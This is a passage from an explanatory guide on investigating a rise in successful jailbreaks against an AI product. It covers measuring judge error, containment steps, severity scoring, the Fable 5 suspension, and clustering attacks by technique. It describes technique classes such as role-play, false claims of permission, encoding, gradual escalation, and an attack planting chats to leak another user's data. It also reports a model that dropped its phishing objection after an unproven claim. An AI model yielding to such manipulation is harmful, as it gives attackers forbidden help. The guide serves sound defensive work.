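The same applies to the judges in Mu's comparison. Even their lowest false positive rate (FPR), 3.9%, is higher than the invented product's reported rate of 3.5%. That set left out refusals, though, and most failed attempts on a live product probably end in a plain refusal, which a judge should recognise easily. An FPR of around 1% on live traffic is therefore plausible, but the team has to measure it on its own logs.

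The team should measure the judge's error rates separately for each week, because the invented product changed its model between the two weeks and the judge's errors may differ between models. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains unbiased when the mix of answers changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is really a success. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests what happens when that assumption fails. He had judges mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology, one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's, which is close to guessing. Using one set of error rates for both models could then make the worse model appear better, with high confidence.

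The formula also fails when the judge misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a live product, where AI agents carry out transactions over several turns, that caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. In one batch it reported none at all. The formula could not provide an estimate of the number of faults in that batch, and only human labels could have put a bound on it. The paper also warns against mixing units. If the dashboard counts messages, the team needs the judge's error rates per message, because rates measured on whole conversations will give the wrong correction.

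### Rescoring and blind relabelling

The team can do a rough check in an hour or two by reading fifty randomly chosen attempts that the judge marked as successes in the second week. About 36 should be real successes if the judge's false positive rate is still 1%, but only about 7 if it has risen to 3%. A result near 36 means the team probably has a security problem, and a result near 7 means it probably has a measurement problem.

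For the fuller check, the team freezes one version of the judge, including its model, instructions, settings, threshold and the code that turns its output into a verdict, and runs it over the stored exchanges from both weeks. If a judge update caused the whole rise, the old version would find about 363 successes (1.5%) in the second week, and the rise would disappear. If the old version is unavailable because its provider has withdrawn the model, the new version works just as well. In the same scenario, it would find about 698 successes (3.5%) in the baseline week, so there would again be no rise. A prompted model can also give different verdicts on the same answer, so it is worth scoring one week twice to see how much the count varies between runs.

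Rescoring with a frozen judge can only detect changes in the judge. If the new model version writes refusals that the judge misclassifies as compliance, rescoring will repeat the error, so people have to read the answers.

Readers should review the answers blind. Each reader sees the request and the answer, but not the week, the model version or the judge's verdict, and the answers from the two weeks are shuffled together. A reader who knows that the new model is under suspicion may be quicker to see forbidden help in its answers, and one who sees the judge's verdict may go along with it.

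The sample needs to include answers that the judge counted as failures. Checking only the answers it counted as successes measures its precision but not how many real successes it missed. If the judge began missing more of them in the second week, it would hide part of a real rise, and checking only the recorded successes would not reveal this.

Sampling judged successes and judged failures separately is more efficient than taking a plain random sample of attempts, because so few attempts are successes. The team can read a large share of the judged successes and then weight each group by its actual size. With labels for 1,000 randomly chosen failed attempts, the team would expect to find only about ten that the judge had flagged as successes. Even with 100 labelled real successes added, the confidence-interval formula from Lee and colleagues would give a true rate for the baseline week of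 0.56%, give or take about 0.7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be of much use.

In the invented product, the team reads all 1,140 judged successes and a random sample of 1,000 judged failures from each week. This takes about 105 hours at two minutes per answer. A smaller team could read 200 judged successes from each week and estimate the precision to within about six percentage points.

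The readers confirm 101 of the 300 attempts judged successful in the baseline week and 607 of the 840 in the next. The other 199 and 233 are false positives, which is 1.0% of the failed attempts in each week (roughly 19,900 and 23,300). Neither a judge update nor the new model's style of answering has raised the false positive rate.

The TPR is harder to estimate. If it is 90%, the judge missed about 11 real successes in the baseline week and 67 in the next, scattered among some 43,000 judged failures. A sample of 1,000 judged failures from each week would contain, on average, about 0.6 missed successes for the baseline week and 3 for the next. Finding 3 in the second week's sample would be consistent with a TPR from about 75% to 98%. The team could get a better estimate by running the judge on a separate collection of answers that people have already confirmed as successes, though those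 may be easier or harder to recognize than the ones it misses in live traffic.

This uncertainty can't explain the rise. If the readers find no misses among the 1,000 judged failures from the baseline week, we can be 95% confident that the judge missed at most about 59 real successes that week, which puts the true rate at no more than 0.8%. The second week's true rate was at least 2.5%, even if the judge missed nothing, so the rate of real successes at least tripled.

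Readers make mistakes as well. Nine people independently labelled 40 answers for the MLCommons benchmark, and Maple and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.54 on whether the answer treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it helped someone carry it out. A single person labelled most of the remaining answers. For a live team, mistakes matter most among the answers judged to be failures. A reader who wrongly calls 1% of these successes will report ten missed successes in a sample of 1,000, when the real number is probably between zero and three. Each of those ten would represent about twenty answers in the full log. A second person should therefore read every judged failure that the first calls a success, and a third can settle any disagreement.

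At the baseline week's rate, 24,000 attempts would have produced about 121 confirmed successes. The readers found 607, which is 486 more. This is close to the 480 extra successes on the dashboard because the number of false ones barely changed. The team can discard the 432 false successes and work from the 708 real ones.

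## What should be done while the cause is still unknown?

The invented product's team now knows that the rise is real but not what caused it, and finding the cause could take days or weeks. At 486 extra successful jailbreaks a week, each day of waiting allows about 69 more. But a hasty countermeasure aimed at the wrong cause would block legitimate users, fail to stop the attackers and perhaps erase the evidence that could identify the real cause.

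Published guides on incident response do not advise teams to wait until they know the cause. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of the general guide from NIST, the US standards agency. It recommends a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, then an estimate of its severity and urgency. The team then weighs a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation. According to the guide, most incidents need some form of containment, meaning steps that stop the incident from spreading.

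The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, wrote the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) specifically for AI systems. The framework places making forensic copies before containment and root-cause analysis after it.

### When a reversible step is worth taking

Suppose the team can make the safety classifier stricter for one harm category on the API, where the success rate doubled. The team expects to know more in three days. If it does nothing until then, about 208 extra jailbreaks will succeed. It thinks the stricter setting has a 50% chance of catching the new attacks, in which case the setting will stop 156 of the 208. Otherwise it will stop none. Either way, the setting will block about 12,000 legitimate requests.

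The team needs a common unit to compare these outcomes. Suppose the average successful jailbreak does $500 of harm, a wrongly blocked request costs $1, and engineers will spend $3,000 worth of time separating the step's effects from the rest of the data.

expected harm prevented = 0.5 × 156 × $500 = $39,000

cost of the step = 12,000 × $1 + $3,000 = $15,000

The step is clearly worth taking at 50% confidence, and it would be at any confidence above about 19% ($15,000 ÷ $78,000).

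The $500 estimate of harm per successful jailbreak is the least certain of these numbers. At 50% confidence, the step pays for itself if the average success does more than about $192 of harm. A team that can't put an exact dollar figure on the harm may still be able to judge whether it is above or below $192.

Withdrawing the whole product for three days would prevent all of the roughly 260 real successes expected in that time, whatever their cause. If the withdrawal cost $2 million in lost business, those successes would have to do an average of about $7,700 of harm each to justify it. Most jailbreaks are unlikely to do that much harm, but one that gives real help with a weapon could.

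The stricter setting does little harm only because it ends after three days. If everyone forgets to turn it off, it will block about 1.5 million legitimate requests in a year. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that the team must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent solution. Each interim step therefore needs an end date and someone responsible for removing it.

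### Interim measures, from easiest to hardest to undo

Saving the logs and configuration affects no users, so the team should do it first, even before confirming that the rise is real. The copy should include the raw prompts and answers, classifier scores and thresholds, model version, sampling settings, system prompts and routing rules. CoSAI stresses saving the raw answers because rerunning the same prompts generally won't produce exactly the same output.

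The team also has to pause any scheduled deletion. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it can study jailbreaks, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the policy creates real difficulties with customers. The saved data will contain private conversations and harmful answers, so few people should have access to it.

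Some containment measures delete evidence. CoSAI's suggestions for assistants with memory include purging the conversation history, which would erase the record of the attack if nobody had copied it. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, recommends securing logs and model versions before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. In the invented product, engineers who already blame the new API route might not think to save the old system prompt.

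The team can tighten one category in minutes and undo the change just as quickly. But once the classifier blocks a request, the log no longer shows whether the model would have answered it, which makes diagnosis harder. The team can recover much of this information by recording which requests the old threshold would have let through and running them later on a private copy of the product. Attackers will also notice the blocks and try something else, so the team shouldn't pool attacks from before and after the change. CoSAI also lists lowering the model's temperature as a quick measure, but that changes the answers every user gets and makes it harder to compare one week with another.

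Limiting or suspending accounts stops known attackers, but the exploit still works for everyone else who has it. The success rate will probably fall even though the product is as vulnerable as before. A suspended attacker who returns under a new name will also look like a second person in the log. On the API, suspending one account could cut off all of a company's users. A cap on requests per hour is milder and lets the team keep collecting evidence.

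If investigators let a jailbreak attacker continue so they can watch, every further success gives the attacker more forbidden help, unless the team has moved the account to a model that can't provide it. In conventional security, teams sometimes redirect an intruder to a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch the intruder. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to the legal department first, and warn that deliberately delaying containment can be dangerous because the intruder may get further in.

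Rolling back means restoring the earlier model version, system prompt or route settings. It also undoes any improvements in the newer version, possibly including better resistance to jailbreaks.

A rollback can help or confuse the diagnosis, depending on how many changes it reverts at once. If the team in the invented example reverts one of its three recent changes and the rate falls, that change becomes the main suspect. If it reverts all three together, the rate may fall just as far, but the team won't know which change mattered. Either way, the team needs to keep a private copy of the newer configuration for testing.

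Withdrawing the model stops every attack, but it also stops all legitimate use and cuts off new evidence. The team is left with its stored logs and its own tests, and can't see how a repair holds up against real attackers. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident can lead a team to suspend an entire system unnecessarily. If the log shows which route each request took, the team may be able to close one route instead of the whole product. The team should also decide in advance who can order a withdrawal. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, engineers carry it out and lawyers advise.

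The team behind the invented product saves everything, then makes the classifier stricter for one category on the API for three days. It leaves the new model version, system prompt and route in place for now, and records when each setting changed.

### Judging severity apart from the rate

The success rate counts every jailbreak equally, so the team has to judge separately how much harm an average success does. The calculation above assumed $500.

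Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score requires expert-level help with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
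- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

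A team with live logs can measure how far an exploit has spread by counting the unrelated accounts using it and tracking how fast that number is growing. The logs also show the range of payloads it has worked on, and the number of tries before a first success gives some idea of the effort involved. Capability gain is harder to judge, because an expert has to read the worst answers and check whether a search engine or another public model provides the same help.

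A jailbreak's severity can also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw, and a zero on that criterion means the finding is rated CJS-0.

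Adding up scores can rank a public, easy and broad technique that offers attackers very little above a secret, narrow one that gives expert-level help. Anthropic therefore treats the total as a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, or if the weakness will take a long time to fix.

The draft covers only cybersecurity, and the industry is still working on a common standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

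### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline because of a disagreement over how severe one jailbreak was. The company had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

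Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary.

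The next day, the government telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the directive as an unprecedented use of such powers.

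The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the warning that it saw Fable 5 as a threat. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

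Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, a small breach in Fable 5's safeguards is worrying because the underlying model is so capable. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access.

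Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of attempts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask and that the government had overreacted.

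The tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but they don't show what a more persistent attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic also described the bypass as involving only routine defensive work. That is hard to reconcile with the exploit code, because Anthropic's published policy lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

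The government may have had motives besides the jailbreak. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, the product notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker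 model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier is a far narrower measure than withdrawal, but 90 minutes would hardly have been enough to train and test it.

Anthropic has since said that it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. That rule doesn't depend on a measured rate, and neither did the government's directive. Amazon's researchers had demonstrated a bypass and shown what it could produce, but neither side publicly cited any rise in successful attacks by users. A team monitoring only its dashboard would have had no warning. When a team receives a report of a bypass, it can reproduce the demonstration, score its severity and search stored logs for other accounts that used the same technique.

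## How are successful attacks grouped by technique?

The invented product's team has 708 confirmed successful attacks, 101 from the baseline week and 607 from the next. It now sorts them into technique groups, each containing attacks that share an exploit, regardless of their payloads.

At a minute per attack, one person could sort all 708 in about 12 hours. A larger product may have tens of thousands of attacks, which is too many to read, so people use software to form draft groups and then check them.

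### From confirmed successes to groups

The team pools the confirmed successes from both weeks and hides the dates. If it grouped each week separately, someone would have to guess which new groups matched which old ones. It groups the attacks using only the users' messages, because the new model version may word its answers differently, which could split one exploit into two groups.

Many of the messages will be copies, since attackers share prompts. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found that 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates. A prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a model has received from an application or its user. It differs from a jailbreak, but the two share many techniques.

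Attackers also change a name or a sentence, so the team needs to catch near-duplicates too. A common method compares the short runs of words in two prompts:

similarity = runs found in both ÷ runs found in either

If two prompts each contain 200 different five-word runs and share 180 of them, they contain 220 different runs in total, and their similarity is 180 ÷ 220, or 0.82. The team might treat anything above 0.8 as a copy. It keeps one copy for the grouping and records how many successes that copy represents, so a role-play frame that worked for forty accounts is processed once but still counts as forty successes.

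Next, a model replaces the words that state the forbidden request with a placeholder, which leaves the exploit. Piet and colleagues make the same separation to retest an exploit with other harmful questions. Grouping also needs this separation. One benchmark in Damianakis and Psounis's collection wraps each of 400 requests in five different templates, and software that groups prompts by meaning could easily put those five together because they ask for the same thing.

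Separating the technique from the payload is harder for some attacks. The team has to decode an encoded attack to find its payload, but also record that the attacker encoded it. In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless questions and works towards the forbidden one. No single message contains the exploit, so the team has to keep the whole sequence.

An embedding model then turns each exploit into a vector, a long list of numbers (5,120 of them for the main model that Damianakis and Psounis used). Texts that the model treats as similar get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is:

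cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

A clustering algorithm groups the vectors. The most common one, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It puts every attack in a cluster, including attacks that resemble nothing else. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions and marks everything outside them as noise. With an ordinary embedding model, it marked 70% of Damianakis and Psounis's templates as noise, so the noise label may be of limited use for spotting new exploits.

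A language model can then read a sample from each cluster, with some attacks from other clusters for contrast, and write a short description. Every text in the sample has already manipulated one language model, so it might manipulate this one too. Damianakis and Psounis told their labelling model to treat each record strictly as data and to quote the words that justified each label. More than 99.5% of the quotes appeared word for word in the records. Genuine quotes let a person check the labels quickly, though they don't prove that the labels are right.

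Finally, a person reads a random sample from each cluster. If all 20 attacks in a sample fit the cluster's description, the team can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the cluster fits it. The person should also compare pairs of attacks from different clusters, because reading one cluster at a time won't show that the software has split one exploit across two clusters.

### Clusters that follow subject or wording

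The main error in this procedure comes from the embedding model. It is usually trained to represent what a text means, so it tends to place two malware requests close together even if one uses role-play and the other a false claim of permission. Vocabulary and style also affect where it places a text.

Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas, a scheme that classifies prompt injections by how the attacker constructs them, and used it to label 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks. They replaced the payloads with placeholders, clustered the templates without using the labels, and checked how often two templates with the same set of techniques shared a cluster.

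They tried the same embedding model with and without one instruction: "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." In the table, "steered" means the version with the instruction.

| How often two templates share a cluster | Same benchmark, same techniques | Same benchmark, different techniques | Different benchmarks, same techniques | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
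| Plain model, 33 clusters | 19.5% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| Steered model, 33 clusters | 47.8% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Steered model, map of 10 clusters | 97.8% | 39.3% | 0.3% | 14.9% |

The plain model barely separated techniques, even within one benchmark. Adding the instruction helped a lot. On the ten-cluster map, 98% of template pairs from the same benchmark with the same techniques shared a cluster. With so few clusters, 39% of the pairs with different techniques did too.

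On the map, only 0.3% of template pairs with the same techniques but from different benchmarks shared a cluster, compared with 15% of random pairs. That comparison slightly exaggerates the failure, because some random pairs come from the same benchmark. But pairs that differed in both benchmark and techniques shared a cluster in 1.3% of cases, so having the same techniques did not make a shared cluster more likely. The wording typical of each benchmark kept its templates apart from those of other benchmarks.

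Adjusted mutual information, which measures how well two groupings of the same items agree, gives similar results. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match. The plain model's clusters scored 0.36 against the technique labels, and the steered model's scored 0.51. Grouping the templates by benchmark alone scored 0.40, better than the plain model's clusters.

In a live product, a popular forum post or one customer's app could be a shared source of prompts, as a benchmark is. If two groups of users word the same role-play trick differently, their prompts might end up in separate clusters, which would make the trick look less common than it is. The effect could be weaker on live traffic because real users' prompts may vary more in style than benchmark templates, many of which come from a single team or program.

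A team can test for this error in its own data by tabulating each cluster by harm category, language and customer. If 95% of the attacks in one cluster are requests for malware, compared with only 30% of all successful attacks, the software has probably grouped them by subject. For a stricter test, the team can combine each of ten known exploits with the same ten payloads and run the 100 prompts through the whole procedure. The prompts should form ten clusters, one for each exploit. If they cluster by payload instead, the separation step or the embedding model isn't working.

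The scores that clustering software reports, such as the silhouette score, are a poor substitute for these tests. A silhouette score is high when items lie much closer to their own cluster than to any other. In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, the highest silhouette score, 0.40, came from a run that discarded 81% of the templates as noise and matched the technique labels barely better than chance.

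### Searching millions of conversations

A team can have a language model summarise each conversation, then embed the summaries instead of the raw text. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) does this by having a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Clio embeds the answers, clusters them with k-means, has a model title and summarise each cluster, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

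To group jailbreaks by technique, a team could ask a model to describe how each user tried to get past a refusal, leaving out the subject of the request. The published evidence doesn't show how well that would work. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio put conversations in the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing, but the categories were topics rather than techniques.

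Clio's ordinary privacy rules would also hinder the investigation. The summarising model leaves out private details, and a final audit by another model removes any cluster description that still contains them. The system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, so an exploit that only three people have found would not appear in the results. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

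These investigations found misuse that single conversations would not have revealed. In one case, many accounts were generating search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked acceptable, but together they were a coordinated spam operation. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed both sets of accounts. Tamkin and colleagues note that simple text matching would have missed the formats used in several of these attempts. In both cases, though, the accounts shared a subject, which makes them easier to cluster than accounts that use one exploit for many different payloads.

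Clio also exposed gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for clusters with high ratings that the classifiers rarely flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of explicit material and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. An unflagged conversation isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak, since the model may have refused.

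Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, or prove that a pattern is absent. They treat its clusters as leads, and Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups run studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that the categories depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. Some questions that worked on a public set of chats produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to find out why. A team investigating jailbreaks can read its own logs, so it should test several wordings against attacks it has labelled by hand. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got round its safeguards, so the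 team won't learn much about jailbreak techniques from the published data.

Attackers can also use hostile text against the summarising system. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, planted chats in a local copy of Clio that made its summaries reveal details from another user's conversation. Using synthetic medical chats, they recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring mitigations. An outside audit of the research programme had not identified any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not consider outsiders planting chats. A team investigating jailbreaks therefore has reason to restrict access to the summaries as tightly as it restricts access to the logs.

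In *JailbreakHunter*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) present a research tool for finding jailbreaks that attackers have kept private. It leaves more of the work to a human analyst, who filters a large chat log for conversations with harmful content and views them on a map that places similar conversations close together. The map also shows 666 jailbreak prompts that earlier researchers had collected. The analyst can then open a conversation and compare each message with the most similar known prompts.

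One researcher used the tool on 399 flagged GPT-4 conversations and noticed a region where it counted 25 of 28 conversations as successes. Many of them opened with similar wording, and the one the researcher examined shared no long passage with the known prompts. It looked like a new kind of jailbreak, but the researcher searched the internet and found that another paper had already described it. If an attack is missing from a team's reference collection, the collection may just be incomplete.

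Another researcher searched for conversations in which the model first refused and later complied. Some users had simply sent the same prompt again. Software that embeds only the last message would miss the repetition.

The tool's map relies on an ordinary embedding model, so it probably also groups attacks by subject rather than technique. The tool counts a conversation as a success if a moderation filter flags any answer, which is much cruder than the human review behind the 708. All nine experts who tried the tool found jailbreak prompts, but Jin and colleagues did not measure how many the experts missed.

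### Labelling against a fixed list

Instead of clustering, a team can write a list of techniques in advance and have a person or a model label each attack. It can then compare the counts from week to week. Clusters can change when new data arrives or when k-means starts from different centres, so "cluster 7" in one run may have no equivalent in the next.

A list of techniques needs rules for borderline cases. PIAtlas, for example, counts giving the model a persona as scenario framing, and a human's claim to hold a role as social engineering. With such rules, a model can label attacks quite reliably. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label records, and one of them labelled 300 without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 87% of those records when using PIAtlas's six broad classes, but for only 56% when using its 34 techniques. A shorter list therefore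 gives more reliable labels, though it may hide differences between exploits in the same class.

The main weakness of a list is that a labeller who has to choose among four techniques will put a completely new exploit in whichever class seems closest, and the team will see growth in a familiar group. A "none of these" class keeps the new exploit visible. The team can then cluster the attacks in that class, read them, and add a technique to the list if several unrelated accounts use the same new technique. After each addition, the team has to relabel the attacks from both weeks.

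The "none of these" class can include plain requests that succeeded without any exploit. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) labelled 110 conversations from a jailbreaking challenge as using no technique, and seven of them succeeded. A team should mark plain requests separately within the class so that they aren't mistaken for an unfamiliar exploit.

Many attacks combine techniques, so the counts depend on how the team handles combinations. Giarrusso and colleagues found that a harmless-seeming context was the most common technique used alone, with 51 cases, while role-play was the most common in combined attacks, with 331. If a team wants its groups to add up to the total, it has to assign each attack one main technique, using the same rule in both weeks. The team can remove each technique in turn, retest the attack on a private copy of the product,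 and choose the technique the attack can't work without, or it can use a fixed order of priority, which takes less work.

The list should also reflect what attackers do, and public collections of clever jailbreak prompts may be a poor guide to that. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* described prompts the security company had recovered from criminals and other users of AI coding tools. Most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Users said they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. In one case, a model objected that a bulk email campaign was close to phishing, then reversed its view after the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his own former users.

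These attacks are hard to cluster because a false claim of permission reads just like a true one from a security tester. Some users also split a harmful project across several sessions and files, or put their claims of permission in stored instruction files. Neither method would show up in a log that treats each conversation separately, so the team should also check the account's other sessions and any saved instructions.

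Cisco Talos gives no counts by technique, and its sample is not random. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the logs came from hackers who had accidentally exposed them online. More careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. The findings are still a good reason to put claimed authority on the list.

### The invented product's baseline groups

The team labels all 708 successes against a list of four techniques plus "none of these", and uses clustering within each group to look for exploits that the list is too broad to distinguish. The 101 successes from the baseline week divide as follows:

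| Technique group | What the attacker does | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Gives the model a persona or a fictional setting | 40 |
| Claimed authority | Claims permission, ownership or a professional role | 25 |
| Encoding | Disguises the request in a cipher, code or altered text | 16 |
| Gradual escalation | Moves from harmless questions to the forbidden one | 15 |
| None of these | Uses no technique on the list | 5 |

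Labelling mistakes distort the count most in the smallest group. If a labeller wrongly moves three attacks from role-play to "none of these", the role-play count falls by 7.5%, but the "none of these" count rises by 60%. A second person therefore reads every "none of these" attack from both weeks before anyone compares the counts.

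## Do the groups show a new bypass or a weakened defence?

The 607 confirmed successes in the invented product's second week could come from a new bypass of unchanged defences or from a weakened defence. The right repair depends on which it is, because rolling back a release won't stop a new bypass, and training a classifier to catch one exploit won't stop the others that a weakened defence lets through.

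### What each explanation predicts

An output classifier usually protects against many techniques. If a release weakens it, several known techniques should start working better at the same time. The rise should begin when the release reaches users and appear across many accounts, including some whose earlier attacks mostly failed. Old attacks the team has saved should succeed more often on the current version of the product than on the previous one.

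When the cause is a new bypass, most of the extra successes fall into one technique group. Only the few people who found the exploit use it at first, and the number of accounts using it grows as people share it. Other techniques succeed as rarely as before. The old attacks do no better on the current product, because none of them uses the new exploit.

A jailbreak prompt can take months to spread. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts in online communities, found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep it off public platforms. A team that suspects a new exploit should therefore search for it in logs from before the release. If the exploit worked then, that would show that the release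 did not create the weakness, though the release might still have made it worse.

### Dividing by traffic

All 708 confirmed successes came through the API. The judge had also recorded 300 successes on the app over the two weeks, but the readers found that all were false positives. API attempts grew from 4,000 to 10,000, so every technique group should have grown 2.5-fold even if the defences worked as well as before. The last two columns show how the 607 successes might divide under each explanation.

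| Technique group | Baseline week | Expected from traffic alone | Defence regression | New bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 | 100 | 230 | 100 |
| Claimed authority | 25 | 62.5 | 150 | 63 |
| Encoding | 16 | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| Gradual escalation | 15 | 37.5 | 87 | 38 |
| None of these | 5 | 12.5 | 45 | 366 |
| Total | 101 | 252.5 | 607 | 607 |

In the regression column, each of the four listed techniques has 2.3 to 2.4 times as many successes as expected from the traffic. "None of these" has 3.6 times as many, but five baseline attacks are too few for a reliable comparison. If attacks arrive independently, a count of five is compatible with a true weekly average of about 2 to 12.

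In the new-bypass column, the four listed groups match the prediction almost exactly, while "none of these" is 29 times larger than predicted. An investigator who compared only the raw counts would see a 2.5-fold rise for every known technique and might wrongly conclude that a release had weakened the defences against all of them.

The invented product shows the regression pattern. This doesn't prove that its defences weakened, because dividing by total traffic assumes that attackers used the same mix of techniques in both weeks. If a forum post had made role-play three times as common among the attempts, role-play successes would have tripled even if the defences hadn't changed. The team can check by labelling a random sample of failed API attempts from each week to estimate each technique's success rate. Those rates could still have risen because the API had attracted more skilled attackers,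 so the team also has to run the same attacks on both versions of the product.

### Replaying old attacks

The deciding test is to replay a stored set of attacks from before the rise on private copies of the old and current configurations, using the same judge and the same number of tries for both. Since the attacks are identical, changes in traffic or in attackers' skill can't explain a difference in the results. "Current" here means the product as it was in the second week, before the team added a stricter classifier setting as an interim measure.

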